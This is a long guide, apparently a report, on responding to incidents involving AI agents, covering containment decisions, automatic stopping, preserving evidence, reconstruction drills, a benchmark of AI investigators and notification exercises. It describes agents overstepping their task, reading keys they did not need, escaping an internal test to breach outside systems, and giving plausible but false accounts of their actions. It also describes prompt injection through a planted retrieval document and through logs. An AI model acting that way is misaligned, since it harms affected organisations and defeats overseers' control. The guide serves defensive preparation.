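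For the software company's retrieval store, the tree might have these branches:

- Staff know which document is harmful. They remove it from the store and the search index, and users notice nothing.
- They don't know which document it is, but they know roughly when the trouble began. They switch to a copy of the store from before that time, and answers leave out anything newer.
- They know neither. They isolate the store, which stops the coding agent and also the customer-support chatbot that searches the same documents. Support staff take over its chats.

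Saul also wants teams to work out how much harm doing nothing could cause. Waiting an hour for the retrieval log does little harm if the coding agent is the only one that can act on what it reads and staff have already paused it, but it could do much more if fifty agents are still reading the store.

Saul recommends tabletop exercises for practising with the tree. These can reveal disagreements about cost, but not a dependency that everybody has forgotten. To find one, a team has to carry out each branch in a replica and see what else fails. The team should repeat this after every major change, because a tree that omits a recently connected service will give the wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing.

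### When software should stop an agent by itself

A decision tree is useful only if somebody has time to consult it. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. According to National Law Review, their recommended practices include automatically shutting down affected trajectories and pausing similar agents. The Vanguard USA reports that the policy should cover monitor outages, tampering with monitors and failures of the controls themselves.

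It makes sense to shut down the affected run and pause similar agents, because there is evidence against the run, while the other agents are only under suspicion and may be able to resume within minutes. But an organisation has to define "similar" in advance, and the right definition depends on the cause. Suppose the software company runs 40 coding agents on the same model, and six of them have read the planted guide. Staff need to pause only those six if the guide caused the incident, but all 40 are suspect if the model overstepped by itself. While the cause is unknown, the cautious choice is to pause all 40, then release the 34 that haven't read the guide once the retrieval log and the guide's edit history indicate that it was the cause. An exercise can test whether staff can quickly list both the agents that run on the model and those that have read the guide.

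Few companies let software stop an AI agent on its own. *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, a PYMNTS article, cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance. Only 11% had software that blocks an agent as soon as it leaves its assigned task, while 38% leave the decision to a human approver and 24% record the event without stopping anything. Waiting for approval can be safe if the action is paused until someone decides, but it is dangerous if the agent carries on in the meantime.

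Automatic stopping is justified when the harm it prevents outweighs the harm from false alarms. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are real, *H* the harm a real incident would do before a person could respond, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless run. Assuming the stop works, it is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes how the data company reviewed 610 sessions flagged by its detector before letting the detector block anything. The company confirmed 21 as genuine detections and found 561 to be authorised work, while 28 remained candidates or needed more context. If only the 21 were real, *H* would have to be about 28 times *C* to justify an automatic stop. If all 28 unclear cases were also real, *H* would have to be about 11 times *C*. These ratios may not hold elsewhere, because the detector looks mainly for cyber misuse by users and the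 company examined its own staff's sessions.

Such ratios easily justify pausing one run. The pause might waste ten minutes of an agent's time, but the agent could delete a database in less time than that. Shutting down a whole service on the same evidence would rarely be worthwhile.

Critics of automatic shutdown also object that an attacker who learns what triggers it can cause an outage without breaking anything, for instance by planting text that makes harmless agents look dangerous. Frequent false stops do lasting harm even without an attacker. The security company Check Point warns in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* that users will try to get around controls that interrupt their work too readily.

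Graduated measures reduce much of the risk that an attacker will trigger containment to cause an outage. Software can be set to pause a single run on one signal, but to require two independent signals to pause a group and a person's approval to close the service. An attacker who triggers the first level then gains little. However, a real incident that spreads quickly will spread further before a person approves the closure. A company whose agents can do serious damage within minutes may accept more false outages than one whose agents only draft reports.

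Check Point proposes an even milder first step, called steering. Software compares each planned action with the agent's original task, blocks it if it is dangerous and offers a safe alternative. Check Point, which sells such controls, tested steering in laboratory experiments, not in a finished product. Steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no controls. Check Point would use steering only for agents that pursue a legitimate task too eagerly, and would stop hijacked agents at once. Responders often cannot tell the two apart at the start, so a sensible policy would pause any agent that needs steering several times in one task.

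The other main reply is a working fallback. *IR-4 Incident Handling*, from NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists orderly degradation, a return to manual operation and alternative technology among the ways to keep an organisation's essential work going. The fallback needs testing at realistic volume. If a support chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day and staff can answer only 300, switching to staff leaves 1,700 questions waiting each day. The team has to decide beforehand whose questions to answer first. A company could switch the chatbot off for one announced afternoon and count the unanswered questions. Managers will then also know how much disruption a false alarm causes.

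Automated containment still needs good detection. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Parnes says the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". An exercise should therefore include a harmless agent that trips the automatic stop. Observers record how long staff take to establish that the agent was harmless, and what disruption the stop caused in the meantime.

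### Containment beyond the operator's own systems

An operator can stop only what it controls. Parnes notes that the October practices call for a laboratory to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", so if the laboratory's agent has entered another organisation's systems, that organisation must revoke its own credentials. The laboratory has to find the right person there, convince them that the call is genuine and tell them exactly what to revoke. An exercise can time these steps with a partner organisation that has agreed to take part. The partner should verify the caller before acting, because someone could otherwise cause a shutdown by making a false request.

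The AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran put forward in July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to halt their own systems. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Jason Rebholz of the agent-security firm Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" today and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. As IT Brew describes it, the House bill would require something more modest. However, a developer's switch cannot stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers.

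Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. He sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it disrupts:

- **Class 0** goes no further than a single data centre, and the developer can usually act without outside help.
- **Class 1** restricts critical infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or cutting parts of the network. Unrelated businesses in those regions would lose service too.
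- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as power on a wide scale. He expects it to affect billions of people through medical, food and water supplies, and would reserve it for a threat that is worse still.

The measures OpenAI and Hugging Face took in July would fall roughly into Class 0, although two companies had to act. Gruetzemacher expects the next step up to be abrupt, because an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve many scattered copies or agents, and closing two or three data centres would not be enough.

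He recommends different methods for accidents and for adversaries. If AI systems are reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, he would use circuit breakers, which cut in automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall sharply. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, he would escalate in stages, each needing more senior approval than the last. He would keep each measure in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting containment earlier could restart the incident.

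Responders may not know which case they face, just as the team in the model exercise cannot name the cause at minute 120. A circuit breaker that resets itself would then be a mistake, and requiring a person to approve the reset would be safer. Gruetzemacher also wants a breaker that somebody has tampered with to disconnect the system by default. That suits a laboratory's test cluster, but in a hospital it would let an attacker cause an outage by damaging the breaker, so the hospital would need a manual procedure ready before adopting it.

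His framework leaves out detection and verification, though he argues that response should work even when they are poor. That is hard to accept for circuit breakers, which need something to trigger them. He himself considers them generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage.

Somani and colleagues at RAND put more weight on preparation. They warn that failures of advanced AI could spread across essential services and expose weaknesses in other sectors, and they call for comprehensive emergency protocols. Gruetzemacher describes their work as focused on organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. Readiness and coordination are also the parts of a response that an exercise can test safely. Nobody can close a cloud region for practice, but a developer, a cloud provider and officials from two countries can work through a scenario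 in which copies of a model are running in both countries. They would have to work out who can order each provider to act, which hospitals use the same data centres, and what happens if one government agrees to a shutdown and the other refuses.

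## Preserving and investigating evidence

Containment and repair can destroy evidence. By the time anyone asks why the coding agent read a key it did not need, engineers may have restarted the harness, removed the planted guide, rewritten the agent's instructions and reinstalled the software on its computer. Each step makes sense on its own, but it removes something investigators could have used.

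One of the ten key practices of October 2026, according to National Law Review, advises developers to preserve weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments, sandbox and network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, as far as an investigation needs them. Logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct each agent's trajectory. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) adds to this list the agent's objectives, permissions and guardrails, and any messages between agents. These records may matter in court because the organisation that built or ran the agent may be liable, as well as the one that suffered the breach.

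### What to keep and what to collect first

The table starts with the evidence that disappears soonest. The times are only examples, and each team has to find out its own.

| Evidence | Why investigators need it | How soon it can disappear | Response step that can destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live environment: running programs, temporary files, the text the model is working from | Shows what the agent had in front of it and what it left running | Seconds to minutes | Deleting or restarting the environment |
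| Credentials used: open sessions, and the permissions behind each key | Shows what the agent could reach, and under which name | Minutes to hours | Deleting an account and its history instead of disabling it |
| Agent memory: notes saved for later tasks | May contain an instruction from an earlier task | Until the next task | Clearing the memory before a restart |
| Trajectory | Gives the order of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results | Hours, if only the harness holds it | Reinstalling the harness |
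| Rejected tool calls | Show what the agent tried and failed to do | Hours to days | Reducing log detail during a flood of alerts |
| Retrieved documents | Preserve the exact wording the agent read | Until the next edit | Removing the planted document |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and settings | Show which rules applied | Until the next edit | Tightening the instructions |
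| Harness and tool versions | The fault may lie in this software | Until the next update | Installing a corrected version |
| Host and network logs | Provide a check on the trajectory | Days to months | Wiping the computer |
| Weights and checkpoints | Allow reruns, and help to date a change in behaviour | Weeks to months | Deleting the faulty version after a rollback |

The text a model is working from is easy to lose. A language model normally keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the conversation each time. When the conversation grows too long, many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary, so the original wording can be lost while the agent is still running.

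Staff tend to overlook rejected tool calls because they had no effect. When the gateway blocked the coding agent's connection, the outside computer received nothing, so the gateway's log may hold the only independent record of the attempt. One refused connection could be a mistake, but forty refusals across several tools suggest the agent kept looking for another route.

Checkpoints can show when a behaviour began. If the copy saved in week six of training oversteps in tests and the copy from week five does not, investigators can concentrate on the training in between. CoSAI also wants operators to track which user inputs enter training data. Without that record, investigators cannot tell whether text from the incident was used to train a later model.

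The on-call engineer should copy the items near the top of the table but need only suspend automatic deletion for those near the bottom. A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but putting a hold on the existing copy may take just a minute.

Log retention matters most to organisations that hear about an incident late. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga warns in TechRadar that the usual 90-day retention period can end before a developer's notice arrives. He cites delays of 72 days at Anthropic and 84 at OpenAI, which would leave 18 and 6 days to save the earliest entries. He also says Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, and the earliest entries would be gone by then.

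ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments on evidence for records that vendors hold. The contracts could list the records in the table and specify how quickly the vendor must freeze them on request.

### Stopping an agent without erasing its memory

The key practices recommend single-use infrastructure, in which the operator creates a fresh environment for each task and discards it afterwards. This gives an agent less chance to carry files or hidden programs into its next task. But the practices also call for preserving environments after an incident, which conflicts with routinely discarding them.

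Suppose the coding agent works in a disposable container, an isolated package of programs and files, and an engineer recognises at 09:30 that the agent is acting outside its limits. If she deletes the container at 09:31, she stops the agent but also erases a script it had downloaded, its notes to itself and the last few minutes of its trajectory, which the harness had not yet sent to the central log. Nobody can then establish what the script did or whether the notes were meant for another agent.

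Instead, she could cut the container's network connection at 09:31, pause it at 09:32, and copy its memory and disk by 09:38 before deleting it. A colleague would revoke the service key in the meantime. The agent can do nothing in the container after 09:32, so delaying deletion by seven minutes to save the evidence adds only one minute of risk.

How much of a container's state responders can preserve depends on the platform. Some platforms delete idle containers after a set time, and some can save the disk but not the memory. The team can check this in a drill where controllers leave one code word in the container's memory and another in a temporary file, then ask the responders to recover both.

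Deleting the container immediately is the right choice if pausing it fails while the agent is sending payments or moving machinery. The playbook should say so, and the engineer should write down the time, her reason and what evidence she knows she has lost. Otherwise an investigator who finds the container missing may suspect the agent or a member of staff of covering something up.

### Showing that nobody has altered the evidence

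A snapshot is a copy of a computer's disk, and sometimes its memory, at one moment. It may contain working keys and the agent's own software, so investigators should open it only on an isolated machine. Starting it on a connected machine could restart the agent.

Logs keep growing, so they need a different kind of protection. Write-once storage accepts new entries but prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. An agent with stolen administrator rights could not delete the record of its actions there. It could still send false entries or stop new ones from arriving, so each entry should carry a sequence number to reveal gaps. MeriTalk reports that NIST may extend its log-management guide to cover forensic evidence from AI systems.

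Investigators check that a copy is unchanged by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short string that software computes from a file, with the hash of the original. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Matching hashes show that the two files are identical, but not that the original was complete or true. The team should keep hashes in a separate system, because somebody who can alter both a file and its hash can hide the change.

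The chain of custody is the record of who has held each item, when, and what they did with it. For the coding agent's container, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | E-07: memory and disk of the coding agent's container |
| Condition | Network cut at 09:31 UTC, container paused at 09:32 |
| Collection | On-call engineer made the copy from 09:33 to 09:38; a security analyst watched |
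| Hash | SHA-256, 3f9a…c27e, computed at 09:40 and saved in the incident ticket |
| Clock | 40 seconds fast against the company's reference clock |
| Storage | Write-once evidence store; two named people can read it |
| Known gaps | Eleven minutes missing from the harness log; cause unknown |
| Transfer 1 | 11:15: analyst copied E-07 to an isolated computer; hash matched |
| Transfer 2 | 14:20: outside investigator received a copy; hash matched |

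The clock entry can change the conclusion. Suppose the agent's computer logged that the planted guide arrived at 02:10:40, and the key store, whose clock was correct, logged that the agent read the service key at 02:10:20. The agent seems to have read the key before it saw the guide, which would point to a control incident. But if the clock entry shows that the agent's computer was 40 seconds fast, the guide arrived at 02:10:00, before the agent read the key, and an attack becomes plausible again.

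### Why a rerun may turn out differently

Giving the agent the same prompt again may not reproduce what it did, even with the right weights. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among them at random. Suppose an agent oversteps in 5% of runs under identical conditions. There is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 reruns would all look normal. Investigators would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

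Conditions during a rerun are rarely identical to those during the incident. A vendor may have updated the model without changing its name, so the logs should include the exact version. Web pages, stock levels and messages from other agents also change. Investigators can hold these constant by feeding the model the recorded tool results instead of letting it call the tools, which also keeps it from repeating the harm. This works until the model makes a call that it did not make during the incident, because there is no recorded result to give it.

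An agent's output can still vary with the random choice turned off. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A server may change the order of its calculations depending on how many requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can decide between them, and everything the agent writes afterwards may differ.

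CoSAI therefore advises operators to preserve the model's raw outputs. Reruns are still useful as experiments. If the coding agent read the service key in 12 of 100 isolated runs with the planted guide and in none of 100 without it, that would be strong evidence that the guide can trigger the behaviour. Investigators would need the original records to determine whether it did so that night.

### What a trajectory can prove

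An intact trajectory shows what text the model received, what it wrote, which tools it tried to use and what the harness sent back, but it does not prove that an action took effect. A payment tool might return "success" even though the bank later refused the transfer, or report an error after the money had been sent. Investigators can establish whether the payment went through from the bank's own record.

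A trajectory also doesn't fully explain why the agent acted. The reasoning a model writes before an action may leave out something that influenced the action. An explanation written afterwards is weaker evidence, because the model composes it from whatever text it now has, which may not include its earlier reasoning. Suppose an investigator asks the coding agent why it read the service key, and it answers that it needed the key to find out why a build had failed. If the build server's log shows no failed build that night, the explanation is wrong. That doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone, since a model can easily produce a plausible reason that has no basis in the records.

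Parnes advises treating an agent's report of its own actions as a claim and checking it against the log of the system it acted on. That log identifies the account, but not who or what was using it. CoSAI recommends recording a trace or session number that links activity across systems. If the trajectory and the build server's log both contain this number, an investigator can match the agent's request to what the server did. Without it, investigators have to match times and addresses, and may be unable to tell apart two agents that share an account.

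### The reconstruction drill

An evidence store can hold a lot of material and still lack a log that investigators need. The reconstruction drill checks for such gaps by having people who did not see the incident reconstruct it from the preserved material.

One team responds to a scripted incident in a replica and saves whatever it thinks investigators will need. The controllers then close the replica. A second team receives the evidence store and its custody records, but may not speak to the responders or look at the original systems. It has three hours to write a timeline, name the source for each event and list what it could not establish.

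Suppose the controllers' record contains 20 events. The second team reports 16, of which 14 are correct and two never happened. It has found 70% of the recorded events, and 87.5% of its reported events are correct. Both figures matter because a team could reach 100% on the first by reporting everything that might have happened.

The controllers then work out why the team missed six events. They keep their own complete copy of the replica's records, so they can compare it with the evidence store:

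- The replica never logged two of the events, so engineers need to change the logging.
- Three were in the replica's records, but the responders destroyed or failed to save them. The playbook should move those items higher in the collection order.
- One was in the evidence store, and the investigators overlooked it. They need practice or better search tools.

If two groups of investigators work independently from the same material and both miss the same event, the cause is more likely to be poor evidence than lack of skill.

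The material should also include some traps. Controllers can alter a file after the responders have recorded its hash, to see whether the investigators check the hash again, or include a summary by the agent that contradicts a network log. The evidence does not explain the eleven-minute gap in the harness log, so teams earn full marks on that point for writing "unknown" and lose them for confidently inventing an explanation.

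The second team also needs a clear question, because reconstructing events takes less work than explaining why controls failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review of the Hugging Face breach was to cover specific questions, not search comprehensively for root causes. An independent investigation can be sound without addressing the question a company's customers care about most.

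### AI agents as investigators

Large incidents produce more records than people can read, so investigators increasingly use AI models for part of the work. National Law Review reports that the key practices advise having people verify the important facts and cross-checking them with models from outside the family that caused the incident. A related model might share the tendencies under investigation. CoSAI warns that the analysis tools can also be attacked, for instance if a log contains instructions aimed at the model reading it, and recommends isolating the tools.

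In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 23 AI models investigate computers after an attack. They broke into ten cloud computers of their own using real attack methods, then froze each disk. Each model worked as an agent in the same harness and received a read-only copy of the disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to report on the intrusion, software vulnerabilities and unsafe settings, and write a repair plan. Only 30–40% of the attack actions had set off alerts, so the model had to find the rest by searching the disk.

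Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a model could earn up to three points for detection by finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying the cause. It could earn two more for planning if its proposed repair was correct and complete. Three AI models graded the reports, and Wang and colleagues averaged their scores.

| Model | Detection | Planning |
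|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

In each of the ten cases, every model missed part of the attack or left a repair out of its plan. All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning. They typically proposed a correct first step, such as removing a malicious file, but left out later ones, such as replacing leaked passwords or checking that normal services still worked. They were also better at finding malicious files and processes (75.4% on average) than at finding the hidden mechanisms that would let an attacker return after a clean-up (58.8%). A conventional scanner scored 2.1% on those mechanisms.

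Written procedures helped. Wang and colleagues gave some models a general investigation routine based on the practice of human responders. The routine contained no answers to the ten cases. GPT-5.4's planning score on one case rose from 26% to 83%, but GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on another case, perhaps because it stopped searching at the end of the routine.

The grading looks fairly reliable. A human expert scored a sample of 60 checkpoints without seeing the AI grades, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.96. The three grading models were also among the 23 models tested, though Wang and colleagues found little sign that they favoured models from their own families. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were also tested.

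*SecRespond* provides only indirect evidence about AI incidents. Its cases are conventional intrusions, many of which ended with cryptocurrency-mining software. The models had no agent trajectories to interpret, and they examined frozen disks, so delay could not destroy evidence. They wrote repair plans but did not carry them out. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten cases, so it produced no report for that case and its average covers the other nine. Newer models may do better. Detection in the Claude Opus series rose from 69.5% to 79.0% over three versions, although not every model family improved with each release.

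For now, an AI investigator seems most useful for searching large amounts of material, with a person checking that the search was complete and the repairs sufficient. A company can test an AI investigator on its own systems by giving it the same evidence as the human team in a reconstruction drill and scoring both timelines against the controllers' record.

### Privacy and legal privilege

An agent's trajectory may contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords that an employee pasted by mistake. The more of this data a company keeps as evidence, the more a thief can steal. Data minimisation, a principle in European and other privacy laws, requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. The possibility of a future incident is a weak justification for keeping every conversation for years.

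Short retention also causes problems, because an organization may not learn of an incident until three or four months later. One compromise is to keep full text for 30 days and, for a year, a thinner record of times, account names, tool calls and document numbers, without the conversations. Investigators could still see that an agent had used a payment tool in March, though perhaps not what led up to it. Replacing the text with a plain hash gives little protection for short items such as telephone numbers, because somebody can hash every possible number and look for a match.

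When staff declare an incident, they should be able to freeze the full records for the affected agents and dates before routine deletion removes them. Only named investigators should have access to the frozen records, and the freeze should have a review date. National Law Review advises that before an incident, companies reconcile how they preserve evidence with their retention schedules, privacy duties and litigation holds (orders to keep material for a lawsuit). An exercise can test this by having a customer ask the company, two hours after the freeze, to delete her data. The privacy officer and the lawyer then have to decide whether the company still needs her records and is allowed to keep them.

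Legal privilege can conflict with sharing what investigators find. It protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court, and sometimes covers work prepared for a lawsuit. The key practices don't cover privilege, so National Law Review recommends conducting investigations and writing after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. But the practices call for giving affected parties timelines and transcripts, and handing over a privileged report can end its protection.

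Legal privilege generally doesn't protect underlying facts, so sending the logs to a lawyer won't make them privileged. Companies can keep a factual timeline for engineers and affected parties, and a separate legal analysis of who may be liable. If they put everything in the privileged analysis, the engineers who need to fix the logging may never learn why it failed.

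## Testing human decisions and notification

Software can raise an alert, stop an agent and save its logs, but people still have to decide whether the event is an incident, whether to halt expensive work, and when to notify the owners of outside computers the agent has entered. An exercise tests these decisions only if participants have to commit to them before they know all the facts.

### Five decisions to force

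In another invented case, an AI developer is training a new model on computers that cost $20,000 an hour to run. At 03:00 an alert shows that an agent in the training run has signed in to a server that doesn't belong to the company. Controllers can use this alert to test five decisions.

| Decision | What the team knows | Who should decide | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an incident? | One sign-in to an outside server, on a night when a security test is also running | On-call analyst | Nobody else starts work, and short-lived records disappear |
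| Stop the training run? | Which account the agent used, but not how it got access | On-call engineer, without asking anyone | The agent may enter more systems |
| Whom to tell? | The server's address and perhaps its owner | Incident leader, with a lawyer on call | The owner cannot protect itself, and legal deadlines come closer |
| What to say? | What the logs confirm, and what nobody has checked | Incident leader for the owner, an executive for the press | Others may tell the story first |
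| When to restart? | Test results for the repaired controls, and the remaining doubts | Senior leaders | Computers stand idle and the launch slips |

The engineer should have the authority to stop the run but not to restart it. A pause is easy to reverse because training can resume from the last checkpoint, though the idle hours and any work since that checkpoint are lost. A restart can release the agent again. The October 2026 key practices leave the decision to restart to senior leadership, The Vanguard USA reports.

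An engineer with written authority to intervene in a run may not use it under pressure. Exercise controllers can test this by having someone posing as the head of research call her at 03:10 and ask her to leave the run alone until morning. If she agrees, the company needs to change more than the wording of its policy.

Staff may also hesitate to declare an incident, since doing so involves lawyers and may start a legal deadline. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting indicators, criteria and severity scores in advance, for near-misses as well as control incidents. The event in the exercise should fall close to the threshold for declaring an incident, because if everybody agrees within a minute, the planner learns little about whether the criteria work.

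The first message to the server's owner has to be useful even though most facts are still unknown. It could say: "One of our AI agents signed in to your server at 02:52 UTC with the account build-7. We have stopped the agent. We don't know yet whether it copied anything. Please disable that account and keep your logs. We will call again at 06:00." A promise that no data left the server would go beyond the evidence, because nobody has read the server's logs. Regulators and investors later examine what a company said while the facts were still emerging, according to *The Decisions That Matter Before, During, And After A Cyber-attack* (2026), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman.

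The same article treats the choice of what to restore first as a commercial judgment that business leaders make with facts from technical staff. Restoring an AI agent also requires leaders to accept a risk to people outside the organization. Controllers can give the executive a scenario with a launch date, an impatient customer and one control that engineers have not yet tested. She should ask about that control, and the scoring should accept a decision to delay restoration as a good answer.

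### Judging a decision by what the team knew

People tend to judge a decision by its result. If the engineer pauses the run for two hours and the sign-in turns out to be a harmless configuration mistake, her managers may remember only the $40,000. If she lets it continue and nothing happens, they may praise her for keeping calm.

Suppose that at 03:20 she thought there was a 10% chance of a real incident, which would do $2 million of damage before morning. Continuing had an expected cost of $200,000, five times the cost of the pause, so pausing was the better choice even though it would prove unnecessary nine times out of ten. But this reasoning holds only if her estimates were sensible at 03:20, and reviewers cannot check that without a record made at the time.

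A timed decision log provides one. Her entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 03:20 UTC |
| Known | Agent signed in to an outside server at 02:52; account exists in the training environment |
| Unknown | Owner of the server; whether tonight's security test includes it |
| Decision | Pause the run |
| Alternatives | Block outside connections and continue; wait for the head of research |
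| Confidence | 10% chance of a real incident |
| What would change the decision | A test plan that lists this server |

An assistant should write the log so that the engineer doesn't have to type during an emergency. He asks for her reasons and estimate when she makes the decision, because an hour later she will have trouble separating what she knew then from what she has learned since. The questions interrupt her and may make her think more carefully than she would without them. A team can limit this by logging only a few major decisions.

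The controllers add a list of the injects she had received by 03:20. Reviewers should also hold the team responsible for information a competent person could have found in the time available, such as a test plan in a shared folder that nobody opened.

Observers who have read the script know from the start that the agent caused the incident, so an analyst who checks for an innocent explanation looks slow to them. One solution is to use two observers. The first has the script and records times. The second, who is outside the team's chain of command, sees only what the participants see and scores each decision before the controllers reveal the ending.

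A company can also measure how much knowing the outcome influences its reviewers. It gives 20 reviewers the same decision log, telling half that the alert was real and half that it was false. If the first group rates the pause 8 out of 10 on average and the second rates it 5, knowing the outcome probably accounts for much of the difference. With only ten people in each group, a gap of half a point could easily be chance.

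Confidence estimates become more useful over several exercises, because a single exercise yields too few to check how reliable they are. About four in five of the statements that staff make with 80% confidence should prove correct. If only half do, the staff are overconfident, and whoever receives their reports should know it.

A fair reviewer of OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test run continue would ask what the on-call staff knew that day about the agents' message board and what the downsides of a pause would have been, even though the decision looks like an obvious mistake now that agents have broken into Hugging Face. The failure to tell incident-response leaders about the board is easier to criticise, because telling them would have taken little effort whatever the board turned out to be.

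### Handoffs between people who need different facts

A sound decision can still fail when one person passes it to another. For example, a security analyst reports that "the account is compromised", meaning that the agent is using it, but the model engineer misunderstands and changes the password. A lawyer who hears that the agent "used an out-of-scope token" cannot tell whether the agent entered someone else's computer.

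Observers can test each handoff by asking the receiver to write two sentences, one on what has happened and one on what they will do next. They compare these with what the sender meant. Different receivers need different facts:

- **Model engineers** need the run, the model version and the time of the first odd action.
- **Lawyers** need to know whose systems and data the agent reached, where those people are, and whether anyone is hurt or in danger.
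- **Executives** need the available choices, the cost of each and the time by which they must decide.
- **Suppliers** need to know exactly which account to disable or which records to freeze.
- **Victims** need the same technical details, and a way to check that the caller is genuine.

Joint exercises with outside partners need an agreed definition of success. Kathy Hsu of AttackIQ, a security firm that sells tests of defences, points out in FedScoop that one team may count an alert as success while another expects investigation and containment. She wants partners to settle beforehand what evidence they can share and through which channels. The FBI aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning a partner from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. A faster warning is of little use to a partner who doesn't know what to do with it, so observers should record both when the sender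 issued the warning and when the recipient could first act on it. They can do this without buying a testing product.

To test how a team copes when a decision-maker is absent, controllers announce that the executive who normally approves a shutdown is on a flight. If the on-call engineer rings three possible deputies in turn and waits ten minutes for each, she loses half an hour. Attackers take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they enter, according to A&O Shearman. The engineer could ring all three deputies at once, or the policy could let her act if nobody answers within ten minutes. Controllers should not name a replacement for the executive, so that the exercise also tests whether the deputy knows he is the deputy.

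If a supplier is unreachable, nobody inside the company can take its place. To test this, the controller playing the supplier lets the emergency number ring for two hours. A good team leaves messages through other channels and meanwhile does what it can alone, such as withdrawing its own keys and blocking traffic to the supplier. The exercise may show that the contract lists no emergency contact. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor duties.

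Warnings can also come from outside. In a simple drill, a controller posing as an employee of another firm calls the company's main number at lunchtime, reports that one of the company's agents is inside her firm's network, and gives an address and a time. Observers time how long the message takes to reach somebody who can stop an agent. The agencies recommend a dedicated channel for such reports, but a victim who can find only a sales number will call that number.

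Companies that use other companies' AI can rehearse responding as the victim of an incident. A readiness questionnaire from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, covers the case in which a vendor's internal test breaches a customer's systems. The customer's plan should set out whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. SANS also suggests a tabletop exercise with two or more severe incidents in the same week, which would show whether the response plans depend on the same lawyer.

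### What AI companies have disclosed about their exercises

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026) reproduces the article. The executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or power and water. It might start with a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test, or with a person finding a new way to misuse an available model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

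OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The word "discuss" suggests tabletop exercises, though OpenAI may hold other kinds too. In its statement, OpenAI didn't say who takes part, how often it holds the exercises, how long decisions took or what it changed afterwards.

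Later press reports add no details of the exercises but vary in tone. Axios wrote that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, whereas NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* says some of them consider it a serious possibility. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares the planning to the Pentagon's war games. All of this rests on a single article with mostly unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence of how well any company could respond.

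Much of the planning Axios describes is political. It focuses on educating members of Congress, and the executives want to shape the laws that would follow a catastrophe. Preparing well for hearings does not ensure that a company can revoke an agent's keys.

The political side is also worth rehearsing. Congressional committees have investigated more than a dozen cyber incidents in recent years, according to Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026), and Congress generally holds that common-law privileges do not limit what it can obtain. Committees may also compare a company's testimony with what it told regulators and customers during the incident.

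But the two rehearsals should be separate. The technical one succeeds when the agent has stopped and the victims know. The political one can take place a week later, with executives answering questions from a mock committee that has read the decision log. If both run together, worry about a hearing may influence the first warning to a victim. Observers can check for this by comparing the engineers' draft with the message sent and listing any facts removed.

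### Triggers and deadlines

A company needs a list of the duties that apply to it before it can time its notifications. The table covers two state laws on frontier AI (the most powerful models) and one data-protection rule.

| Rule | Applies | What starts the clock | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services |
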